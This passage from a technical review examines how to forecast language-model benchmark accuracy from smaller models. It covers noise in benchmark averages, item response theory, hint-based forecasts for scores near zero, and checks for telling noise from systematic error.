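The average score across benchmarks can be much easier to forecast than the individual scores. In Heineman and colleagues' results, the forecast for the average of all 30 benchmarks was off by 1.0 points, while the forecasts for individual benchmarks were off by 9.2 points on average. Averaging checkpoints also reduced the forecast error for the mathematics average from 11.3 to 2.3 points.

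However, five single benchmarks, including HellaSwag and SocialIQA, had smaller errors than the overall average. Some were also less noisy than an average. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the noise was 0.2% for TriviaQA and 0.3% for HellaSwag, compared with 0.5% for the average of all the knowledge benchmarks. One noisy benchmark can make an average much noisier. If nine benchmarks each have 0.3 points of independent noise and a tenth has 5 points, the average of all ten has about 0.5 points of noise. Without the tenth, it would have 0.1.

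Heineman and colleagues therefore suggest relying on a single steady benchmark when an average has a low signal-to-noise ratio. Some of their evidence for this is doubtful. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report 4.9% noise in the knowledge average, about twice that of the noisiest knowledge benchmark they list. The likely cause is a single faulty or unusual checkpoint among the 30. When they estimated this noise from five randomly chosen checkpoints, 83% of the estimates were less than twice the value from all 30, which matches the chance that a random five would leave out any one particular checkpoint.

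Averaging can also reduce the amount of usable ladder data. In a small trial, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct formula to the average of ten benchmarks. They applied their usual cut-off of 5 points above chance to each benchmark, so the fit excluded any small model that missed it on even one.

### Estimating ability with item response theory

Test designers developed item response theory to compare people who have answered different exam questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* applies it to language models. In the fuller of its two versions, the probability of a correct answer is

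P = σ(d(θ − z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. The simpler version sets d to 1 for every question.

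For a forecast, the method assumes that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ = a·log C + b

The forecast for the whole benchmark is the average of P over all its questions. Earlier models' answers provide the difficulty and discrimination of each question, so only a and b have to be estimated for a new series of models.

Ordinary item response theory uses only right and wrong answers. *Item Response Scaling Laws* instead uses the probability a model gives to the correct option, adjusted for the option's length. It treats each measured probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean P and variance P(1 − P)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less scatter. The fit then minimizes the Beta loss:

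loss = −Σ log f(y; P, φ)

Here y is a measured probability, f is the density of the Beta distribution at y, and the sum covers every model and question. Like task loss, these probabilities can improve before any answer changes.

In a simulation with 100 questions, the simpler formula needed only two simulated models to recover the questions' difficulties almost exactly, while using right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models. The simulation favoured the method because the simulated probabilities followed the assumed formula and had very little noise.

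### Choosing each question from the answers so far

Once the questions' difficulties are known, a program can choose questions to suit the model being tested. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that should be most informative next. For right-or-wrong answers, the information from a question is d²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With d equal to 1, a question at the model's own level provides 0.25 units. A question three units harder provides only 0.045, because the model will almost certainly get it wrong.

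How questions are chosen seems to matter more than the formula used to score the answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that scores varied less from one training step to the next when questions were chosen adaptively rather than randomly. With 500 randomly chosen questions, scores varied more under item response theory than under plain accuracy. Adaptive choice also improved model rankings over random choice much more with 10 questions than with 500.

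Madaan and colleagues had earlier tested fixed sets of 100 questions that other researchers had chosen using item response theory. Compared with the full tests, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.2 to 2.1 points on HellaSwag and from 0.8 to 1.8 on ARC-Challenge. The HellaSwag increase is about what 100 random questions would produce if their noise were independent. On ARC-Challenge, the chosen questions were less noisy than random ones would be under the same assumption, but still much noisier than the full test.

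### How well the item response forecasts worked

The main test in *Item Response Scaling Laws* used 6,612 checkpoints of the models trained on 25 text collections, with 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The researchers used five collections to estimate the questions' properties. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, fitted the scaling law to smaller models and predicted the ranking of the one-billion-parameter models.

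| Benchmarks | Decision accuracy with the Beta loss |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About equal to an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same kind of probability |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend |

The paper attributes the failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, so an adaptive test on BoolQ has only a narrow range of difficulties to choose from. The paper also describes HellaSwag as extremely noisy. HellaSwag's full score is steady mainly because the benchmark has many questions, and a 50-question test loses that advantage.

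These results are about rankings, but the paper also reports forecast errors for a different task. The researchers estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easier questions in a benchmark and used it to forecast the same checkpoint's results on the harder ones. They also used ability estimated from ARC Easy to forecast results on ARC-Challenge. The paper describes the errors as low, and the two ARC benchmarks gave almost identical estimates of ability, with a correlation of 0.99. But the test only covered existing models, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be when forecasting a larger model's results. Also, the forecasts were of the probability of the correct option, not of accuracy.

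A smaller experiment forecast how often 12 existing models would solve a problem at least once in many attempts. With only 50 attempts per question, the item response method usually had lower errors than the standard method. Because the experiment forecast results for more attempts rather than for larger models, it also doesn't show whether the method helps predict a larger model's performance from a ladder of smaller ones.

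The paper's figure of 99.9% fewer questions compares 50 questions with all 37,682. Testing a model on ten benchmarks takes 500 questions, a saving of 98.7%. The five collections used for calibration also need the full set of questions, so the whole experiment required about a fifth of the usual testing. The saving grows if a developer can reuse the calibration. But a new benchmark has no earlier results to calibrate from, and the paper warns that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not hold under another.

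### What the Olmo 3 developers changed

*Olmo 3* used several of these methods to choose training data and other settings. Besides dropping BoolQ, it replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where these were available. It based these changes on signal-to-noise ratios, measuring the signal on ten outside models trained with similar compute.

The developers took CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the input or output of a short program, out of the average of the programming benchmarks because it was noisy enough to dominate that average. They continued to report it separately because it measured an ability that the others didn't. For the remaining programming benchmarks, they generated more answers per problem, which raised the signal-to-noise ratio further.

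Olmo 3's developers also grouped benchmarks that ranked models similarly, based on about 23,000 scores from 70 models, and averaged the scores within each group. They kept four other benchmarks out of development and tested Olmo 3 on them only after its release, which guards against choosing training data that suits only the selected tests. The report presents these changes as a way to improve development decisions and doesn't measure their effect on forecast error.

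## What can be forecast when small models score near zero?

If every ladder model scores near zero, their accuracies show no real trend to fit a curve to. Forecasters can instead give the models part of each solution, which raises even small models' scores, and then use those scores to estimate the score without help. On one ladder, a forecast made this way came within three points of the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. It required worked solutions to every question and several training runs for most model sizes.

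### Why the floor differs from ordinary noise

Suppose two ladder models take a 500-question test. One has ten times the compute of the other, but both are guessing, with a 1% chance of getting each question right. Each will get about five right, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The table shows what a standard two-constant sigmoid forecasts for a target with 100 times the compute of the larger model.

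| Correct answers, smaller model | Correct answers, larger model | Forecast for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 68% |

The models are equally weak in every row. A gap of at least five correct answers would occur by chance about 15% of the time, and a gap of nine less than 1% of the time.

With a much longer test, both scores would settle at 1%, and so would the forecast. The forecast would then be repeatable, but if the target actually scored 26%, the forecast would still be 25 points too low, because measuring the scores more precisely can't help when they aren't changing yet.

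A model can improve even while its score stays near zero. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it will probably score zero on 500 problems both times, despite the tenfold improvement. More attempts at each problem would reveal the improvement, but they wouldn't help if the chance were truly zero, and they can mislead if the correct answers are lucky guesses. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer from GSM8K's training questions scores 2.6% on the test.

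Small models seem to score very low on Minerva MATH 500, but not zero. Heineman and colleagues cut their relative error on it from 306% to 31% by averaging checkpoints. Averaging couldn't have changed the error if every score were zero, so at least some of the ladder checkpoints must have solved some problems.

The forecast was unstable, though. Extending the ladder to about one billion parameters should have reduced the error but instead raised it sharply, to 52.5%. The forecast of task loss stayed within 1%, so almost all of the error came from converting loss into accuracy.

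### Three kinds of hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues make each benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H. At H = 0 the models take the original test. The researchers tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
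- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the smaller model writes.

For truncation and masking, the solution leaves out the final answer so the model can't copy it. GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, advanced models wrote ten correct solutions per problem and then rewrote them without the answer. A check found that only 4 of the 600 AIME solutions and 2 of the 1,760 for Humanity's Last Exam still revealed the answer.

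Logit mixing works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The mixed score is

mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose the small model gives a wrong token a logit of 2 and the right token 0, while the teacher gives them 0 and 3. If these are the only two tokens and the temperature is 1, the small model alone picks the right token 12% of the time. With H = 0.5, the mixed logits are 2 and 1.5, and the chance rises to 38%. With H = 1, they are 2 and 3, and it rises to 73%. At very high H, the teacher's logits determine the choice.

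The main test ran the models in Marin's Delphi ladder, trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, on the first 256 GSM8K test problems. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level.

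### From hinted scores to a forecast

The researchers fit one formula to the scores of all the small models at all the hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters when the models don't form a compute ladder. F is the floor, below which the forecast can't go. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. β₁ sets how much a tenfold increase in scale helps, β₂ sets how much a hint helps, and β₃ moves the whole curve left or right. The researchers forecast the target's score on the original test by putting in its C and setting H to zero.

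For an invented example, let F = 0.02, L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35.5. The formula then gives these accuracies for three ladder models:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 8% | 62% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 27% | 88% |

A standard scaling law uses only the "No hint" column, which is flat. The other two columns show that increasing compute tenfold has the same effect on the score as raising H by 0.25. A target model trained with 10²³ operations has 100 times the compute of the largest ladder model, which is equivalent to raising H by 0.5. Without a hint, it should therefore match that model's score at H = 0.5, which is 27%.

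The fit also has more data. Testing two models at eleven hint levels gives 22 measurements to fit six constants, while a standard fit would have two measurements for two constants. The 22 measurements aren't independent, because random variation in a model's training run affects its score at every hint level.

### Why some hints are useless

Making a test easier doesn't necessarily provide new information. Suppose the test program supplies the correct answer to a random half of the questions. Any model that would otherwise score zero now scores 50%, however close it is to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this and got very poor forecasts. They also proved more generally that if the score with hints depends only on the hint level and the score without them, hints can't improve the best possible forecast.

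A hint is useful only if it reveals differences between models that score about the same without it. A partial solution can do this because a slightly better model makes better use of it.

### How close the forecasts came

The Delphi model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Logit mixing forecast this score to within 3 points using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced that error to 12 points.

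The paper also describes a standard forecast for the same target as too high, but that forecast comes from a different fit, which used only the three smallest models. The largest of these had about 1/5,600 of the target's compute. Both descriptions can be correct because small chance differences between near-zero scores can tilt the curve up or down.

For the other tests, the researchers used families of publicly released models that had received further training after pretraining. They averaged the forecasts made with truncation and with masking. When fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard method forecast almost 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points. The hinted forecast for the largest model was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons, which covered different families and numbers of fitted models. Over all the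 families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

A two-step forecast still has to convert task loss into accuracy, so using task loss doesn't remove the floor problem by itself. On Delphi, fitting both steps to the small models gave forecasts close to zero, with errors of 16 to 24 points. Marin's two-step forecast also drew on other models' results. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested a version with eleven stronger outside models in the second step, the accuracy curve fitted well. But the target was near the steep part of that curve, so small errors in its forecast loss became large errors in accuracy. A developer training a model stronger than any public one would also have no such outside models to use.

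### Noise still matters with hints

Delphi originally had a single training run for most compute budgets. The researchers added runs so that every budget below 10²³ operations had three seeds, and averaged the scores at each budget. Over nine fits with different numbers of ladder models, the mean error of the logit-mixing forecasts fell from 10.2 points with the original seeds to 3.3 points with the averaged scores.

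Hints raise the ladder scores enough to show a measurable trend, but the scores are still affected by noise. Repeated training runs can then make the measurement of that trend more precise. Without hints, repeating the runs would mostly have given a better estimate of the floor score.

The nine fits use overlapping sets of ladder models and forecast the same target, which was trained only once, so their errors aren't independent. The researchers also chose their formula after examining results from whole model families, including the large models. The errors could be larger for a new family.

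### What the method assumes and requires

The formula assumes that hints and scale trade off at a constant rate. In the invented example, raising H by 0.5 always adds 3 to the number inside σ. If the step from no hint to H = 0.5 actually added 3.5, while larger hints behaved as assumed, the target would score 18% instead of 27%. The mistake wouldn't show in the unhinted ladder scores, because they would all still be near zero.

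The researchers checked the assumption by comparing their single formula with separate curves for each model and each hint level. The table gives the mean gap between the fitted and measured scores.

| Hint | One formula for everything (points) | Separate curves (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Truncation | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Logit mixing (Delphi only) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Assuming a constant rate does not worsen the fit for logit mixing, but it does for the other two methods. These differences were measured on models included in the fit, and errors can grow with extrapolation. Beyond ten times the compute of the largest fitted Delphi model, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone. Averaging the two forecasts worked well because their errors offset each other, which may not happen on another model ladder.

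Partial solutions also help only if the model can use them. Under truncation, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12%, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the final answer. Logit mixing helped them more, but it requires a teacher model that splits text into the same tokens as the smaller models. For Delphi, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt.

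The researchers had no comparable outside teacher for the released families, so they used the second-largest model in each family as the teacher. On Qwen2.5, some smaller models then scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models' logits were closer together, so the same value of H gave the teacher more influence over them. When the two models disagreed at H = 1, the teacher's preferred token ranked first 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

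The test cases are also limited. Of the five families, only Delphi was built as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe, and the others have only five or six models each. The main results also exclude combinations of family and benchmark in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. An appendix covers three further combinations. A developer can't make this selection in advance, because whether the target will stay at zero is part of what they are trying to forecast. Excluding families that never score above zero also removes cases where the method might give a false alarm.

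### Earlier ways round the floor

Two earlier methods used many more attempts per question or some extra training on the task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept sampling answers until the model got a question right. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. Both extrapolated much less far than the Delphi forecast:

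| Method | What it forecasts | Target's compute ÷ largest fitted model's |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Accuracy | 1,000 |
| Repeated sampling | Chance of a correct answer | About 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Where scores leave the floor | 1.9 to 4.3 |

The 2.6 comes from the models that Hu and colleagues trained and is not a known limit of repeated sampling. For fine-tuning, the researchers did test how far ahead the method worked, and the resulting range covers four benchmarks.

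Repeated sampling estimates a model's chance of success as r/K, where K is the number of attempts it needs to produce r correct answers. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts, so they could detect chances of about 1 in 100,000. They used the results of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast those of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast by fitting a curve to the average over all questions, and another by fitting each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

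| Test | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, trained on code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

These forecasts were accurate for scores that an ordinary test might record as zero, but the target score was still near zero on two of the four tests. The method also needs more attempts as the chance of success falls. On three of eight tasks in a separate set, the smallest models produced no correct answers in 100,000 attempts per question. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests either, because random guessing scores 25%, which hides small improvements. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried multiple attempts as another kind of hint and found that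 they generally improved on the standard forecast but did less well than partial solutions.

Fine-tuning lets weaker models rise above the floor, and more training examples let still weaker ones do so. Snell and colleagues described accuracy with a flat line that bends upwards at a particular pretraining loss:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. They found that E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D as

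E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. To forecast where an ordinary model would leave the floor, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal test prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), the forecast E was within 0.1 nats of the measured value (a nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits). The method worked at about four times the compute of the fitted checkpoints on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

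An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored only 0.16% on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues forecast that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats lower. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach this loss, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. None of the open Llama 2 models was that large, so they couldn't check the forecast.

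## Which forecast errors are not caused by noise?

When a forecast's error is many times the noise in the scores, something other than noise has probably gone wrong. The table compares four forecast errors that Heineman and colleagues report for the 13-billion-parameter target with the checkpoint noise in that model's score. Their paper lists the errors and the noise separately and doesn't give the ratios.

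| Benchmark | Target's checkpoint noise | Relative forecast error | Error ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 13.0% | 9 |
| MedMCQA | 0.8% | 19.7% | 25 |

The target's noise could explain the errors on HellaSwag and SocialIQA but not those on ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA.

The comparison is only fair if both columns use the same answer format. The scores implied by the errors match those from ranked classification, but the noise table doesn't state its format. A mismatch would hardly matter for the two large errors. Even if the ARC-Challenge noise of 0.9 points came from a format in which the model scored 90, the noise under ranked classification would be only 1.3 points, and the forecast missed by 8.4.

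Noise in the ladder models' scores could add more error, because extrapolation magnifies it. In the largest of Bhagia and colleagues' ladder models, ARC-Challenge accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over the last ten checkpoints. Extrapolation would have to magnify this about 20 times to produce an eight-point error. In the earlier straight-line example, it magnified the noise only 2.5 times, so larger differences between training runs or a more flexible curve would have to account for the rest.

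It is less clear whether noise causes the MedMCQA error. Averaging each ladder model's last five checkpoints changed the error only from 7.7 to 8.0 points, so checkpoint noise isn't the main cause. But the relative error was 8.8% with a ladder that stopped at about one billion parameters, less than half the relative error with the longer ladder. Because the forecast changes this much with the choice of ladder models, much of its error could still come from chance variation in particular training runs.

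### Where the ARC forecasts went wrong

Bhagia and colleagues tested each step of their forecasts separately. The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter target. For the middle column, they put the target's true task loss into the accuracy curve.

| Benchmark | Forecast of task loss | Accuracy from the true loss | Complete forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
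| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the forecast loss was too high and the accuracy curve was too low, so the two errors added up. On WinoGrande and BoolQ, the errors partly cancelled each other out. A developer who checked only the final BoolQ score would think the method had worked very well.

The forecasts for both targets were 8 to 11 points too low on ARC-Challenge and ARC Easy. This agreement suggests a systematic error, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts all came from the same 16 ladder models, and one unlucky set of training runs could have lowered them all.

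The fitted constants are another clue. The exponent for model size was 0.79 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.23 on MMLU. These constants imply that, for the largest ladder models, limited model size accounts for less than 0.05 bits per byte of the loss on ARC-Challenge, but about 0.3 on MMLU. The ARC-Challenge formula therefore predicts almost no further gain from a larger model. An unusual exponent can be a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong. OpenBookQA's exponent was 0.69, and its loss forecasts were off by only about 1%.

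Bhagia and colleagues also fitted the loss using compute alone instead of model size and data. For the larger target model, this cut the loss error on ARC-Challenge from 9.4% to 3.5% but raised it on MMLU from 0.2% to 5.2%. Both fits used the same ladder models and scores, so the choice of formula alone can change the error by several percentage points.

### A change that small models don't show

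The answer format can produce an accuracy curve that a ladder of small models would not reveal. Bhagia and colleagues also tested their target models in the lettered format, where the model picks the letter of an answer. Accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose rapidly, then improved slowly. On every task, the rapid rise came at around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and around step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

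A sigmoid can't fit this path. The two models also had different accuracies at the same task loss, which contradicts the main assumption of the second step. To forecast MMLU in this format, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each target's own checkpoints from after the rise. The forecasts missed by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but they needed checkpoints from as far as halfway through the smaller target's run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's. Steadier ladder scores couldn't have replaced those checkpoints, because small models only guess in this format.

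### How common are irregular curves?

The 39% of cases in which Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to a linear scaling law were 18 of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. The researchers sorted the other 28 by shape:

- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter.
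- Trendless: scores show no clear relationship with loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay flat and then rise suddenly.

These shapes can have different causes, so the 61% figure is not the share of tasks with systematic errors. The noisy tasks may follow an ordinary trend hidden by scatter. A breakthrough task doesn't fit a straight line, but it may fit a sigmoid if some ladder models score above the floor. Inverse and nonmonotonic curves are the best evidence that the usual formulas have the wrong shape, though on a short test even these could be due to chance.

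A task may look trendless because the models tested cover too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ looked trendless in the 200 checkpoints that Lourie and colleagues took from Magnusson and colleagues' models, but a trend appeared in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range. This is expected, because halving the range in a linear fit doubles the uncertainty of the slope if the number of models and the noise stay the same.

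### The same benchmark with a different curve

The two groups of researchers had ten tasks in common, and their results differed on three of them, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson and colleagues'. The two groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. MMLU scores improved in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and scatter.

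The choice of text used to measure loss can matter as much as the choice of test. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher than the RedPajama models at the same loss, probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly even if they handle English well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training collection looked better.

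The models' benchmark scores were identical in both versions, so noise can't be the cause. A developer who uses one recipe for the ladder and the target can avoid much of this problem, because every model has the same kind of training data. The risk is greater when a fit combines models from different sources, as Meta's Llama 3 forecast did by including Llama 2 models.

Forecasts can also be wrong because training methods change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fitted curves meant to lie above 98% of models' scores at each level of compute, then checked them against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, too many of the newer models scored above the curve. Forecasts based on older models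 would therefore tend to be too low for newer ones on that benchmark, however precise the measurements were.

### Direct fits against two-step fits

Krajewski and colleagues compared four ways of forecasting accuracy on the same set of trained models. They fitted each method to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The two direct methods were their own two-constant formula and a "broken" scaling law, a six-constant power law whose slope changes at one point.

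| Method | Mean error (points) | Mean relative error | Standard deviation of relative error across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 1.5 | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Direct, with one change of slope | 2.0 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 4.7 | 6.4% | 3.3 |
| Two-step, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% | 7.0 |

The direct fits were more accurate on average, and their errors changed less when the researchers moved the cutoff between the models used for fitting and the models being predicted. This is consistent with the researchers' argument that errors compound in two-step forecasts.

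The paper describes the figures in this comparison as averages over all its benchmarks, but the averages for both direct methods match its separate results for only five multiple-choice tests: ARC Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and SciQ (science exam questions). Over all twelve benchmarks, the two-constant formula had a mean relative error of 4.7%.

The better direct formula also depended on the benchmark:

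| Benchmark | Two constants: error (points) | One change of slope: error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 |

HellaSwag's scores typically fluctuate by only a few tenths of a point, so noise can hardly explain a three-point error over such a short extrapolation. The two-constant formula probably has slightly the wrong shape for HellaSwag. On ARC Easy, the six-constant formula's extra flexibility made the forecast worse, either because the curve followed chance variation in the fitted scores or because it bent in the wrong place.

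These results seem to conflict with those of Bhagia and colleagues, whose single-step fit missed by more than 30 points on average. However, that fit did worse than their two-step forecast on only four of the eight tasks, and its errors on those four must have averaged more than 50 points to bring the overall average above 30. A curve with slightly the wrong shape wouldn't normally miss by that much. More likely, the fitting program converged on useless constants, as it did on CommonsenseQA.

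The single-step fit also estimated more constants and extrapolated much further than the direct fit of Krajewski and colleagues. Their results show that a simple direct fit can work well over a short distance, but not that it would beat the ladder recipe over a long one.

### Replacing the formula with a neural network

A method that isn't tied to a particular curve can show how much of the error comes from the formula. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which forecasts the rest of a training run from its first 20%, had a mean absolute error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The logistic law converts average loss on general text into accuracy. The researchers gave it the true loss at each later checkpoint, so none of its error came from forecasting loss. But unlike the network, it didn't use the run's earlier accuracies.

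MMLU largely determines both averages. Counting its 57 subjects as separate tasks, along with nine other benchmarks, gives 66 tasks and reproduces both published figures. The results for individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Logistic law: error (points) | Neural network: error (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.5 | 87% |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 0.7 | 72% |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 1.4 | 56% |
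| MMLU (average over subjects) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 43% |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.3 | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 12% |

No method can predict random fluctuations that haven't happened yet, so they can't have caused the error that the network removed. The network could have removed some error due to the luck of a particular run, because its input includes that run's early scores. But Madaan and colleagues found that changing the seed moved HellaSwag scores by only about 0.2 points, far less than the 3.5-point improvement. Nearly all of the logistic law's error on HellaSwag was therefore systematic. On BoolQ, most of the error remained, which is consistent with noise, although the network may also have missed a real pattern.

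About 90% of the overall improvement came from replacing the logistic formula with a network that took past accuracies as input. The other 10% came from giving the network the probabilities of individual tokens in a sample of text. This breakdown doesn't separate the benefit of dropping the formula from the benefit of using the run's own history, which a ladder forecast lacks.

The test also put the logistic law at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 collections of text, then applied it to new runs. The law's error was about four times as large on model families with different training data, sizes and designs as on new seeds of familiar models. Even on familiar designs, a single curve didn't fit every size. In an ARC Easy example, it was too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with a billion. A curve fitted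 to a developer's own ladder would avoid the mismatch in training data, but it could still fit some sizes poorly.

### How to tell noise from systematic error

A developer can look for systematic error in three ways:

1. Repeat the fit using ladder models trained with other seeds, and see how much the forecast changes.
2. Leave out the largest ladder model, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and forecast the score of the model left out.
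3. Record whether each forecast is too high or too low, and look for misses that keep the same sign.

Suppose a developer trains the whole ladder k times and gets k forecasts with a standard deviation of s points. If the target's own noise is t points and there is no systematic error, the average forecast will typically miss by about

√(s²/k + t²)

Adding ladders reduces the first term but not the second, because the target is trained only once. The table shows two invented benchmarks on which the target scores 68, with five ladders and one point of target noise.

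| Five forecasts | Average miss (points) | Typical miss from noise alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 74, 75, 76, 77, 78 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 60, 66, 71, 82, 86 | 5 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the forecasts agree with one another but not with the target, so the curve is probably wrong and more training runs won't help. In the bottom row, noise alone could easily explain the miss. A real example is the hinted forecasts that improved when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds.

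Using different checkpoints instead of different seeds takes much less compute. But checkpoints from the same run share some of the same random variation, so their forecasts will agree too closely, and noise can be mistaken for systematic error.

Leaving out the largest model is useful because the developer can do it before training the target. Suppose six ladder models, evenly spaced in log compute, score 27, 30, 35, 42, 50 and 58 on one benchmark and 27, 34, 38, 47, 48 and 60 on another. For each benchmark, the developer fits a straight line to the smallest three models and forecasts the fourth, then adds the fourth and forecasts the fifth, then adds the fifth and forecasts the sixth.

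| Model forecast | Miss on a benchmark with a curved trend (points) | Miss on a noisy benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| Fifth | −4.0 | +4.5 |
| Sixth | −3.8 | −4.7 |

The misses are similar in size, but on the curved benchmark the forecasts are always too low. Three misses aren't enough to be sure that the error is systematic, because three independent misses would all have the same sign by chance a quarter of the time. Six would do so only about 3% of the time. Successive forecasts also share most of their data, so repeating the forecasts with other seeds gives better evidence than adding more steps.

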